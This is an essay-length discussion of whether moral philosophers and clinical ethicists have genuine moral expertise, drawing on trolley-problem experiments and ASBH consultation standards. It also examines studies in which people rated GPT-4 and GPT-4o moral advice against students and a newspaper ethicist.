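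In one scenario, a man on a pier sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim with an ending about the fisherman's death. The other scenarios tested the effects of describing outcomes as gains or losses, sorting the same costs into different mental accounts, adding a decoy option, and making the participant the person who acts.

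Across all five scenarios combined, the wording changed both groups' verdicts. The effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When each scenario was analyzed separately by a strict standard, philosophers showed an effect only in the puzzle about gains and losses, while laypeople showed one in both that puzzle and the shark case. By a looser standard, the wording influenced laypeople in four of the five scenarios and philosophers in three.

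Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that moral philosophers have a genuine advantage in some cases, most clearly in the shark case. This is the best experimental evidence in philosophers' favour, but there is not much of it. Schwitzgebel asked on the blog where they described their results whether they had corrected for multiple comparisons. Wiegmann answered that they had not and that the shark result would not survive the correction, though he would still bet on it. A reader also suggested that talk of killing or saving hints at what the man intends, which might matter morally. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests the man wants the fisherman dead. If laypeople read that into it, the philosophers at least understood the case better.

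The scenario that varied who acts produced no clear effect in either group. This casts doubt on an earlier finding against philosophers. Tobia et al. had found that philosophers judged a choice differently depending on whether they imagined themselves or somebody else facing it. Non-philosophers did too, but in the opposite direction. Horvath and Wiegmann think the effect is probably not real in either group, and mention another failed replication.

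By contrast, *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* tested the philosopher Peter Unger's suggestion that people would stop objecting to the push if they had several other options, even irrelevant ones. The participants included both laypeople and moral philosophers, and the extra options raised the ratings for pushing. Results about order, gains and losses, and extra options therefore count against the claim that philosophers judge cases better than other people, while those about the actor's point of view probably do not.

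### What a familiar case can test

Philosophers have usually met the trolley problem many times before an experimenter shows it to them. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that this familiarity makes the 2012 results hard to interpret. Someone who has taught a case for years would naturally repeat her usual answer when asked about it again. The order of the cases should then make no difference to her, even if her usual answer rests on a bias from decades ago. Since the order did affect the philosophers' answers, they must have been doing something other than repeating their usual ones.

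Rini considers four explanations. Some participants may not have been real experts, some may not have been paying attention, and some may never have formed an opinion. None of these would undermine the expertise defence, which concerns careful judgements by trained people. The fourth explanation, that some philosophers' opinions changed from one occasion to the next, is more serious. Rini argues that even this is harmless if the philosophers know their opinions change and so avoid building theories on them. It would be a problem only if they wrongly believed their judgements were stable.

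Many philosophers may have had no firm opinion. In an earlier PhilPapers survey, only 47.9% of philosophers simply accepted or rejected turning the trolley, while the rest leaned one way or gave some other answer. Evidence also suggests that people can tell which of their judgements are firm. Rini cites a study by Jennifer Cole Wright in which the order of cases had less influence on judgements that non-philosophers made confidently.

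The 2015 study was partly an answer to this criticism, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman had seen before it was published. About 40% of their philosophers said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and the order of the cases affected them no less than it affected the others. That weakens Rini's defence considerably, though a single question about stability is a crude measure, since a professor may be reluctant to call her professional opinions unstable.

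Rini recommends asking the same philosophers about the same cases at two different times, letting them say they have no settled view, and recording how confident they are. New cases would also help, though Rini doubts researchers can make them unfamiliar without making them irrelevant to philosophy. Kilov and colleagues used new cases to compare philosophers, laypeople and AI systems.

### Following students through a degree

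Following students as they learn is better than comparing professors with other people, because such a comparison cannot separate the effect of studying philosophy from the kind of people it attracts. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel, of the University of Warsaw, followed 226 philosophy undergraduates and a control group. They asked the students for their verdicts on a broad range of philosophical cases after each semester for three and a half years.

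The philosophy students' verdicts did change, but Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023) reports that the researchers concluded the students had only learned the standard interpretation of particular cases. The researchers found no sign of a general skill that would help the students judge cases they had not been taught.

This result bears on the transfer claim more directly than the experiments with professors do, because it concerns the effect of training. It also shows why agreement with philosophers is a poor measure of improvement. A student who says that two cases are alike before a lecture and different after it will look more expert to her lecturer. She may well be right to have changed her mind, because the standard interpretation may be correct and she may understand the argument for it. But if she has only memorised it,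 she is like the employee who follows the handbook, and she will be no better prepared for a case like Tom's.

Undergraduates have much less training than professors, and the study may have ended too early for a general skill to develop. The 2015 results make that less likely, because even specialists showed no such skill on the trolley cases.

### Asking when expertise shows itself

The evidence so far does not suggest that philosophers judge cases better in general, but it does not rule out an advantage on some cases. *Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* proposes that researchers ask under what conditions philosophers' expertise shows itself, instead of whether philosophers are moral experts. Horvath and Wiegmann similarly discuss a "piecemeal" version of the expertise defence, in which enough data might show that philosophers resist a particular influence in particular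 circumstances. They admit that nobody could identify these influences by reflection alone, and wonder whether such a patchy advantage would still count as expertise.

The proposal is sensible, because skill can depend on conditions. A person who drives well in daylight may drive poorly at night and still have real driving skill. Plausible conditions to test include whether philosophers do better on general questions than on particular cases, with a week to think rather than a minute, when they can write down their reasoning, or when colleagues can object. A researcher could give philosophers and equally educated people an unfamiliar question, let a random half of each group work on it in these favourable conditions, and see whether the philosophers gained more from them. Improvement in both groups would not be enough, because it would show only that time and discussion help everyone.

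Researchers would also have to name the conditions in advance. If they make twenty comparisons between groups that do not differ, on average one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Somebody who wanted to defend philosophers could publish that one and explain afterwards why philosophers should excel there. The shark case needs a fresh test for this reason. Even if an advantage appeared repeatedly, it would usually be only in steadiness.

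### What philosophers believe about themselves

Philosophers are more optimistic than these experiments would suggest. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a global survey in which 49.5% of respondents credited philosophers with both better analysis and better judgement, 38.9% with better analysis alone, and 10.7% with neither. The remaining 1% or so credited them with better judgement alone. Roughly half the respondents therefore accept something like the transfer claim, or at least its usual conclusion.

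The survey measures belief in expertise rather than expertise itself, but Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan cautiously suggest that the belief may be some evidence of expertise, because philosophers have long experience of their own work and should know what they are good at. They compare philosophers to doctors, whose confidence that they can diagnose and treat illness gives us some reason to think they can.

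But philosophers seldom get feedback on their moral verdicts, as doctors do when patients get worse, and people who have spent their lives on a subject have an obvious motive to think that it has improved them. In the 2015 study's small test of self-assessment, philosophers who claimed expertise on the cases they were judging gave no steadier verdicts than those who did not. The survey is better evidence about skill in analysis, for which there are tests with correct answers. Almost nine in ten respondents said philosophers are better at it.

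### Analysis, conduct and slower work

Philosophers do well on those tests. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an earlier study in which philosophers did better than other people on short mathematical problems with a tempting wrong answer, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much more skilled than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, the review by Prinzing and Vazquez that left the cause open, also found philosophers better at logical reasoning, more reflective and more open-minded on average. Not every kind of teaching seems to help. A forty-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known reasoning puzzle.

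The evidence is therefore fairly good for skill in analysis, which is one part of theoretical expertise, but poor for verdict expertise. This combination is possible because a person can be excellent at working out what follows from a judgement even if she made that judgement because of the order in which she saw the cases. The experiments barely test moral sensitivity, since each scenario states the relevant facts in a few lines and participants don't have to notice them for themselves. Rini mentions a series of studies by Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which ethicists appeared to behave no better than other people, but moral conduct is not direct evidence of how well they judge.

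Defenders of the transfer claim can reply that the experiments do not test how philosophers normally reach a verdict. Philosophers usually work on a question for months, discard judgements they are unsure of, and show drafts to people who disagree with them, whereas the experiments had them read two short stories and choose a number. Lohmar's argument that preparation improves a verdict is about the longer kind of work, and a median of 98 seconds allows little preparation. Rini similarly distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers might at first be as easily swayed as anyone else and still reach better verdicts by checking their judgements repeatedly.

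This is a fair objection to the view that the experiments refute the transfer claim, but it isn't evidence for the claim, since nobody has shown that the slow work brings philosophers closer to the truth. The slow work also starts from intuitions about cases, and if all the colleagues first met the cases in the same order, discussion may not reduce the effect of that order on their judgments.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested that this may have happened. Thomson introduced a version of the trolley problem in which the sidetrack loops back towards the five, so that the boxcar would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. Many moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the boxcar here too, and Otsuka wondered whether this is because Thomson presented the case alongside the ordinary switch. He gave his own students the push first and then a looping case, and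 most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either. In the discussion below his 2012 post, Schwitzgebel mentions that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at whether the order of cases in published papers on the trolley problem is related to the papers' conclusions. They noticed no strong relationship, which is mildly encouraging for the defenders, but Schwitzgebel thought the question deserved a more systematic search.

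## Expertise in medical ethics

Expertise in medical ethics might be possible even if nobody is an expert on morality in general. People who advise hospitals repeatedly face the same few kinds of question, with doctors, lawyers and published guidelines to help. The trolley experiments, by contrast, tested people on a question that almost nobody will ever face.

In their introduction to the essay collection *Moral Expertise*, Jamie Carlin Watson and Laura Guidry-Grimes point out that many people are scandalised when a doctor asks an ethicist about the morality of a treatment plan, though nobody minds when a doctor asks a kidney specialist about kidneys or a psychiatrist about how depression affects a patient's ability to make decisions. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was well known that ethics has no experts, and he singled out medical ethics as an especially implausible attempt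 to produce some. Even so, hospitals in the United States need some means of handling ethical concerns to gain accreditation, and by 2011 more than 100 British hospitals said they had one.

### What a hospital ethicist does

A clinical ethics consultant helps people decide what to do about a particular patient when they are unsure or in conflict about a question of values. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) sets the profession's standards in the United States. It circulated a draft of the third edition of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* for review and has since published the finished book.

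In the draft, a consultation begins when a patient, relative, doctor, nurse or administrator asks for one. The consultant reads the records, talks to the people involved, explains the relevant concepts and norms, works out which options are ethically acceptable, and tries to help everyone agree on one. ASBH calls this ethics facilitation. The doctor in charge may decline to take part but cannot veto the consultation. Consultants should generally decline to give a quick informal opinion about a particular patient (a "curbside" consultation), because whoever asks may have the facts wrong or leave out somebody whose view matters.

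ASBH distinguishes case consultations from work on general questions. A consultant who is asked whether the hospital should ever switch off pacemakers can review the literature and help draft a policy. If she is asked whether to switch off one patient's pacemaker, she normally has to talk to that patient or whoever decides for him. Lohmar's argument gave more reason to trust philosophers on general questions like the first than on particular cases like the second.

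Clinical ethicists also have little time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, a seminar may serve a good purpose even if it leaves students more confused than before, but at the bedside somebody has to make a decision. The clinical ethicist will usually be wary of bringing up ethical theory there because the other people involved have neither the time nor the inclination to discuss it.

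### What the profession requires

ASBH divides its requirements into knowledge, skills and personal attributes. Sorting the knowledge and skills by subject shows that few of them directly concern what is right.

| Kind of requirement | Examples from ASBH's draft | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical facts | The usual course of common illnesses; the terms doctors use in diagnosis and prognosis | Doctors |
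| Law and policy | Who may decide for a patient who cannot; hospital rules on withdrawing treatment | Lawyers and administrators |
| Professional consensus | Codes of ethics; guidelines on futile treatment | Anyone who looks them up |
| Mediation | Giving everyone a hearing; noticing who holds power in a meeting | The people in the meeting, up to a point |
| Theory | Utilitarian, Kantian, virtue and feminist approaches; reasoning from principles and from cases | Examiners in philosophy |
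| Judgement about what ought to be done | Saying which options are acceptable; weighing them | Nobody, without using moral judgement |

The checking problem affects the last row. ASBH says that a consultant with basic skill can list the ethically supportable options, while one with advanced skill can weigh them and link each to a justification. But it also accepts that nobody can judge the quality of a consultation from its outcome alone, and gives this as a reason for setting standards for the process.

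Few consultants could master all of this. Most hospitals use small teams. Every member needs basic competence in every area, and for each area at least one member needs advanced competence. A consultant who works alone must have advanced competence in every area. ASBH no longer supports consultation by a full committee, partly because some hospitals had relied on the committee's size to make up for knowledge that none of its members had.

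The personal attributes include compassion, courage, honesty and humility. The first edition discussed these under "character", and some scholars prefer "virtue", but ASBH chose "attributes" because it seemed value neutral. This reason is odd, because a list that includes courage is not value neutral.

Consultants can also take a voluntary examination. According to ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020), candidates for the May 2021 sitting needed a bachelor's degree in any subject and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience within the previous four years. They had three hours to answer 110 multiple-choice questions, 100 of which counted toward their score. Gathering and sorting the facts and views in a case made up 32% of the examination and ethical analysis 28%, and the rest covered process and the evaluation of consultations. Candidates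 did not need a philosophy degree, so the profession does not depend on the transfer claim.

To set the pass mark, experts estimated how likely a minimally competent candidate was to answer each question correctly. If their estimates averaged 70%, the pass mark would be about 70 out of 100, before an adjustment for measurement error. This procedure determines how many answers a candidate must get right, but the answer key can only reflect experienced consultants' judgments and guidelines about what a doctor ought to do.

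ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* describes the credential as "affirming basic competence". In an earlier scheme, reported in *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential*, trained raters assessed portfolios of candidates' consultations, which was closer to the actual work. According to Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program*, the field has no clear consensus on how to assess competence.

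### A man who refuses an amputation

Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe a 45-year-old man with a gangrenous leg who has been refusing an above-knee amputation that would probably prolong his life. The infection now threatens to kill him soon, and as he gets worse it has become unclear whether he can still decide for himself. His wife believes he isn't thinking clearly and would choose to live, and she pleads with the surgeon on duty to operate despite his refusals. His son says his father strongly opposes being disabled and would rather "die with his boots on". The nurses are increasingly uncomfortable about letting him die of a treatable illness. The surgeon cannot reach the senior doctor in charge, so he calls for an ethics consultation. Watson and Guidry-Grimes leave the case open, but a consultant could make considerable progress on it.

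The most urgent questions are how long the operation can wait and whether drugs or a smaller operation would gain a day or two. Severe infection can make people delirious, and if treatment might clear the man's head by tomorrow, it would be better to wait and ask him again. Surgeons and psychiatrists have to answer these medical questions. ASBH expects ethics consultants not to give clinical advice, even if they are doctors.

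Next, someone must assess his capacity, meaning his ability to make this particular decision. Roughly, he must be able to understand the choice, see that it applies to him, reason about it and say what he wants. A psychiatrist can find out how much he understands, but how much he needs to understand is partly a moral question. A strict standard makes doctors more likely to overrule a patient who understands his decision, while a lax one makes them more likely to let a confused patient die. Some bioethicists think the standard should be stricter when more is at stake. Others object that the same patient could then have the capacity to accept an operation but not to refuse it.

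If the patient has capacity and knows that he will probably die without the amputation, the answer follows from settled norms. ASBH treats it as well established that such a patient may refuse any recommended treatment, even if his family and doctors disagree. His wife therefore cannot authorise the amputation. A consultant can tell her this without using ethical theory, and should do so even if he privately thinks that her husband is giving up his life needlessly.

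If the patient lacks capacity, somebody else must decide, and the consultant's knowledge of the law helps to establish who. It will be the person he appointed in writing or, if he appointed no one, the relative whom the law ranks first, often the spouse. If it is his wife, she should choose what he would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. She should go by his best interests only if nobody can tell what he would have chosen.

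A good consultant would therefore ask her and her son what the man said when he was well, whether he was already refusing the operation before he became confused, and whether anyone has told him how people live with an artificial leg. ASBH requires consultants to know the perspectives of disabled people, and his horror of disability might rest on a false picture of it, although some well-informed people would share his horror. Asking such questions takes moral sensitivity and the narrower judgements that Jones and Schroeter emphasise. The answers may also settle the matter. For instance, if he signed a statement last year refusing amputation even at the cost of his life, his wife's pleas should not override it.

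But suppose that he probably lacks capacity, the evidence about his wishes is mixed, he is still saying no, and the surgeon expects him to die tonight. Let *p* be the probability that he would refuse the operation if he were thinking clearly. Let *M* be how bad it is to take the leg of a man who would have refused, and *D* how bad it is to let a man die who would have agreed. The expected harm of operating is *pM* and that of holding back is (1 − *p*)*D*, so operating has the lower expected harm if *p* is less than *D*/(*D* + *M*). If the two wrongs are equally bad, the team should operate if *p* is below 50%. If letting him die is four times as bad, they should operate unless *p* is above 80%.

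The consultant's inquiries can improve the estimate of *p*. But no scan, statute or guideline gives the ratio of *D* to *M*, and one consultant could put it at one while another with the same training put it at ten. Some would also reject the calculation, because they think that cutting off the leg of a protesting man, who might have to be held down, is a wrong that one may not trade against other wrongs. The verdict is therefore still contested after the medicine, the law and the professional norms have been taken into account, and nothing in ASBH's requirements shows that consultants reach it more reliably than other thoughtful people.

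A consultant who knew only the settled norms could still be very useful in this case. If the man turns out to have capacity, the worst mistake would be to operate because his wife begged, and the consultant could prevent that.

### Recommending a course of action

ASBH allows consultants to make recommendations, which it says are often helpful and often what the person who requested the consultation wants. Most concern how the decision is made, such as contacting a daughter or assessing the patient's capacity. Consultants should also advise against unethical proposals, and in some fairly simple cases they can say that only one proposal is justifiable. Where several options are acceptable, they should be careful about recommending one and should not impose their own values.

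In ASBH's example, a terminally ill woman with decision-making capacity wants her doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Her family will not "give up", and under their pressure she agrees to wait. The consultant may explain to the family why her wishes matter, but should not unduly influence her choice between stopping now and waiting. ASBH admits that there is a fine line between educating people and unduly influencing them.

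One argument for making recommendations is that only listing the options isn't neutral, because whoever has the most power is then likely to get their way. In the amputation case, that could be a frightened surgeon under pressure from the patient's pleading wife.

The best objection is that consultants already make moral judgements when they sort options into acceptable and unacceptable ones. ASBH asks for restraint in choosing among the acceptable options, but deciding which options are acceptable may be the more important judgement. If consultants lack expertise in knowing what is right, it is unclear why anyone should trust them to make it.

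ASBH answers that the lists should reflect prevailing ethical and legal norms. *An Introduction*, an essay on ethics "after morality", describes the same thing in less flattering terms, saying that the ethics of secular consultants is whatever ethics has become dominant by being established in law and public policy. It also notes that only about sixty of ASBH's roughly 1,600 members gave feedback on the previous edition of the *Core Competencies*.

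ASBH's expectations of consultants in religious hospitals support this description. Their work should be consistent with the relevant doctrine, such as the directives for Catholic health care. If a woman who is due to have a caesarean asks to be sterilised during the operation, a consultant at a Catholic hospital will say that its directives forbid this, while a consultant at a public hospital will see no objection. Both are doing their job competently, but if the question is whether sterilisation is wrong in itself, the two hospitals' positions cannot both be right.

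A defender of ASBH could reply that strangers with different moral views need a common rule, and that a publicly agreed one is fairer than the private convictions of the consultant on call. That seems a good reason to follow the prevailing norms. But in Dowding's terms, this reason gives consultants governance authority, and the objection was about content authority.

### Three accounts of the expertise

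The philosophers Iltis and Sheehan would settle part of this dispute by clarifying the language. They hold that an expert in ethics is an expert in knowing what ought to be done. Anyone who claims this expertise must therefore say what moral truth is and how we know it, or explain how expertise in something else makes a person better at judging what ought to be done, and by what standard. They accept that a consultant may be an expert in some clear domains, but doubt that ethics is one of them, and conclude that consultants should not be called ethics experts.

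Their advice would prevent a good deal of confusion. A hospital that advertises an "ethics expert" encourages people to infer that someone who knows ethical theory also knows what is right, whereas one that advertises a specialist in patients' rights and mediation does not. It may be too much to require a theory of moral truth before recognizing moral experts, because people knew who was good at arithmetic long before anyone had a theory of numbers. But others can check the answers in arithmetic, and where they can't check an expert's answers, it is fair to ask what standard those answers should be judged by.

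Kovács instead distinguishes hard expertise, the ability to determine the right course of action for other people, from soft expertise, which is mainly sensitivity to values. On his account, traditional medicine credited doctors with hard expertise. If a surgeon knew what was right as well as how to operate, he was entitled to amputate a patient's leg for the patient's own good. Bioethics arose as people became more aware of moral pluralism. Kovács concludes that it is a denial of hard expertise and is itself a soft form of expertise.

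His distinction fits much of what consultants do. The consultant who asks the son what his father said about disability is finding out what the father values, and does not need to share those values. But the change from hard to soft expertise depended on a firm moral judgment that a competent patient's values should prevail over his doctor's. An old-school surgeon would reject that judgment. So bioethicists still tell people what they ought to do. They mostly tell doctors to respect patients' decisions, and they can call their expertise soft because this instruction has become so familiar.

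Kopelman asks whether bioethicists have a single expertise that nobody else has, which she thinks they would need for bioethics to become a separate discipline. She examines several candidates, including philosophical ethics, reasoning from cases, knowledge of regulations, political advocacy and the method of applying a few broad principles, and finds that none qualifies. She concludes that expertise in bioethics comes from many professions and fields.

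ASBH's small teams, in which a nurse, a lawyer and a philosopher supply what the others lack, are much what one would expect if Kopelman is right. The expertise can still be real if she is. Surveyors are not the only people who know about building, law or arithmetic, but few people know all three, and a house buyer is wise to pay for the combination. Ethics advice is harder to check, though, than a surveyor's report, which is shown to be wrong if the roof falls in.

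### Claiming too much for the field

Knowing a field's rules is different from knowing what is right in it. In the mid-twentieth century, many doctors thought it proper to conceal a cancer diagnosis from the patient. An expert on professional custom in 1955 would have correctly described this custom and advised doctors to follow it, without necessarily knowing whether it was right.

Today's rules may contain mistakes too. ASBH's draft allows for extremely rare cases in which a medical team asks whether it may withhold a treatment option from a patient, and the consultants do not tell the patient that the team asked, because doing so would reveal the option. ASBH wants every such case reviewed. A patient who later found out might still be right to feel wronged, even if the consultant knew the rule and applied it correctly.

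People also wrongly expect somebody who is good at medical ethics to be good at ethics generally. Suppose Nadia asks a hospital consultant what to do about Tom's taxi claims. The consultant will probably be good at listening, at separating the facts from the feelings and at asking who else might suffer, so Priya has a fair chance of coming up. But the main norm in hospitals, that the patient decides, doesn't help here, because Tom doesn't get to decide whether Nadia reports him. The consultant also has no comparable knowledge of payroll fraud or employment law, so the advice would be sensible but not expert.

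Expertise may not even transfer between neighbouring parts of medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that respect for individual choice dominates current thinking about doctors and patients, while research ethics remains paternalistic in some ways. Review boards protect volunteers from "excessive" risks and worry that payment will unduly influence the poor. A consultant used to letting patients take risks might be too permissive on a review board, or the board might be too protective. Someone who had worked in only one of these settings would have learned its norm but might have no reason to think it the better one.

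### Learning from one ethicist

MedEthEx, an early computer program built to advise doctors, shows how much of this expertise must already exist before a machine can copy it. As Schuster and Kilov (2025) explain in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a professional medical ethicist trained the program on cases that a doctor might meet, such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated the intensity of four duties: to respect autonomy, to avoid harm, to do good and to be just. She then marked the response she judged right, all things considered. Using inductive logic programming, an early form of machine learning, the program searched for a logical rule that would derive all her verdicts from her ratings, and applied the rule to new cases.

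A simplified example with invented numbers shows what such a rule might be. Suppose the trainer honours one patient's refusal of treatment, rating autonomy at 3 and the good that treatment would do at 2. She overrides the refusal of a second patient, who is confused, rating autonomy at 1 and the good at 3. Both decisions fit the rule "follow the higher number" and the rule "honour the refusal if autonomy is at least 2". In a third case, with autonomy at 2 and the good at 3, the first rule requires overriding the refusal and the second requires honouring it. Whichever the trainer chooses, the program will adopt a rule that fits her decision.

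So before the program starts, a person has already noticed what matters in the case and judged how much it matters. For the man with the gangrenous leg, someone would have to enter a number for autonomy. To choose that number, they would have to know how much weight his refusal deserves while he is confused, which is what his wife, his son and the surgeon need to find out.

MedEthEx is designed only to approximate what its trainer would advise. Suppose it matched her on 95% of new yes-or-no cases, and she was right on 80% of them. It would then be right on between 75% and 85% of them, depending on whether it differed from her when she was right or when she was wrong. It might avoid some slips that she makes when tired, but it would repeat any mistake that she makes consistently. The program also needs a definite answer for every training case, so it cannot learn from two ethicists who disagree.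 Schuster and Kilov add that the four duties are open to dispute.

An obvious remedy is to use many trainers. Schuster and Kilov discuss systems that learn from the moral judgements of large numbers of ordinary people, and the Condorcet jury theorem, which researchers cite to support this approach. If each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

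Crowds are excellent at labelling photographs because most people are usually right about them. Schuster and Kilov argue that this is not true of controversial moral questions. On the contested version of the amputation case, nobody has shown that people's chance of being right is above one half, and people who grew up with the same attitudes to disability do not judge independently. Training on a hundred ethicists instead of one would have the same problem if they had all learned from the same guidelines.

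Today's language models do not need anyone to rate the duties, because a doctor can describe the patient in ordinary words. Passing ASBH's examination would be good evidence that such a model could apply the field's norms, which would be useful on a ward at night. It would provide little evidence about the model's verdicts in contested cases, because a multiple-choice question needs an answer that the examiners agree on. A fair mark scheme for the hard version of the amputation case would have to accept either decision and give credit for the steps before it, such as asking whether the man's confusion might clear and what he said before he fell ill.

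A doctor who types a case into a chatbot is also asking for a curbside consultation, and ASBH's reason for declining those applies here too. The surgeon might describe the gangrene, the refusal and the weeping wife but forget to mention the son. A consultant who came to the ward would probably meet him, but a model given only the surgeon's account would not learn about him unless it asked whether anyone else knew the patient well.

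## Why people rate AI moral advice as expert

When researchers have asked people to compare moral advice from a language model with moral advice from a human, people have often preferred the model's. This preference might show that the model explains moral considerations well, that its verdicts are usually correct, or only that people like the way it writes. The explanation a study supports depends on what the raters compared and what the researchers asked them.

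### GPT-4 and the philosophy students

In an early study of this kind, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) described ten misdeeds, from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each was or wasn't wrong, then paired the best student answer to each with GPT-4's first answer. 286 American adults compared the pairs without knowing that a computer had written half the answers.

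On average, participants judged GPT-4 the more intelligent author in about three more of the ten pairs than they did the student, and sided with GPT-4 in about two more. They saw no difference in compassion. The overall effect was large by the usual statistical standard (r = −0.64), but its size depends more on how many participants favored GPT-4 than on how strongly they did. Averaged over all the qualities, the median participant favored GPT-4 in 1.4 more pairs than they did the student.

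In the robbery pair, the student and GPT-4 both called the act wrong, so anyone who preferred GPT-4's answer must have done so for some reason other than its verdict. GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety, his autonomy and the cycle of addiction. The student mentioned the robber's bad intentions and added that the victim was hard-working, which was not in the scenario. A preference for GPT-4's answer is some evidence that it is skilled at explanation, which is part of theoretical expertise, though it was compared only with beginners in philosophy. Participants also tended to judge GPT-4 the better person, but a few lines condemning someone else's robbery are no evidence of how the writer behaves.

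### A columnist and GPT-4o

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared AI with a stronger competitor in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The Decoder describes the design of their two studies in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other Americans.

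In the second study, 900 people rated the advice that GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah gave on 50 dilemmas. Appiah is the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. People rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Their ratings of nuance did not differ significantly.

The checking problem applies to raters too, so a rating of "correct" may not measure verdict expertise. If most raters think that an advice-column reader needn't invite her estranged father to her wedding, they will mark advice that agrees with them as correct, whether or not they are right. A rating of "thoughtful" depends less on the rater's own verdict, because anyone can notice whether the advice takes the reader's mother into account. GPT-4o had no clear advantage in nuance, which may be the quality most closely connected to an ethicist's training.

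### How the claim changed

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2024) had made a stronger claim in the subtitle of a preprint of the same work, *Large Language Models as Moral Experts*, which was that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* also quotes the preprint's claim that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

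The published title replaced "outperforms" with "rivals" and added the word "perceived". In the preprint's abstract, people rated GPT-4o's advice "more moral" and the models "outperformed" a renowned ethicist. The published abstract changed these to "slightly more moral" and to participants having "perceived" the models as surpassing one. The corrections matter because the study measured only how people judged the advice, not whether it was better.

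Some press reports left out the qualification. The Decoder began accurately by saying that people consider GPT-4o's advice superior, but its headline said that the model outperforms human experts, and the article ended by saying that modern AI systems can match or exceed them. Scientific American was more careful and kept the word "seem" in its headline. Neuroscience News made a similar mistake about the study of philosophy students. That study found a preference for GPT-4's explanations over undergraduates', but the article was titled *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*.

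The claim can grow in steps:

1. Raters slightly preferred GPT-4o's advice to Appiah's on most measures.
2. GPT-4o's advice was better than Appiah's.
3. GPT-4o is better at moral reasoning than human experts.
4. GPT-4o is an expert on what is right.

The study supports only the first claim. The second also requires assuming that the raters could tell which advice was better. The third replaces one columnist with human experts in general, and written advice with moral reasoning. The fourth depends on the same shift in the meaning of "expert" that led Nadia to the lecturer. All four might be true, but a reader who sees only the headline will probably think somebody has tested the third. Journalists were not solely to blame, because the preprint's title already made the second claim.

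### Useful advice

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also compared a model with Appiah, using GPT-4 and twenty dilemmas from his column. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate so that differences in style would not decide the result. Their 2023 pilot study had 187 raters: 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of 18 academics and clergy, of whom 17 responded.

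Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two sources. Others saw both pieces of advice without knowing who had written them and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's advice in 57% of cases overall, with rates of 59.6% for the online group, 51.3% for the business students and 55.5% for the experts. Only eleven experts were assigned to make these choices, and their result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

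Advice can be useful without being correct. Nadia may find a chatbot very useful if it helps her see that Priya is at risk and drafts a calm opening sentence for her talk with Tom, even if it also recommends the wrong thing. A rating of usefulness therefore reflects the adviser's help with the whole problem, including the parts that a Weak Moral Expert could do. People also seem to want a verdict. In the main experiment that followed, participants liked the AI's advice less than they had expected to on four dilemmas, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah had said clearly what to do in these cases, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

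That experiment had 642 participants in three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from an AI rather than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. The second group read both pieces of advice, labeled by source, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. The third group, which saw no labels, found the AI's more useful in 53.7%.

The rise from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the researchers also switched from asking whom people would consult to asking which advice was more useful. The effect of the labels is clearer because both groups read the same words, so the labels must have changed at least about 7% of the choices. Someone who can't judge the advice could reasonably treat a label as a clue to its quality, but then their rating isn't an independent judgement of the advice.

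Meincke and colleagues admit that their participants judged the content of the advice and its delivery together. Yet they say their results affirm that AI can deliver ethical advice "of expert quality". Their evidence is that people found it about as useful as an expert's.

### Style and agreement

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference for GPT-4 to its style of language rather than better moral thinking. The original study provides some support for this. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had limited the length of GPT-4's. When participants later learned that a computer had written some of the answers, about 70% said that the two kinds differed in word choice, and as many mentioned length. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o also used more moral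 and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage.

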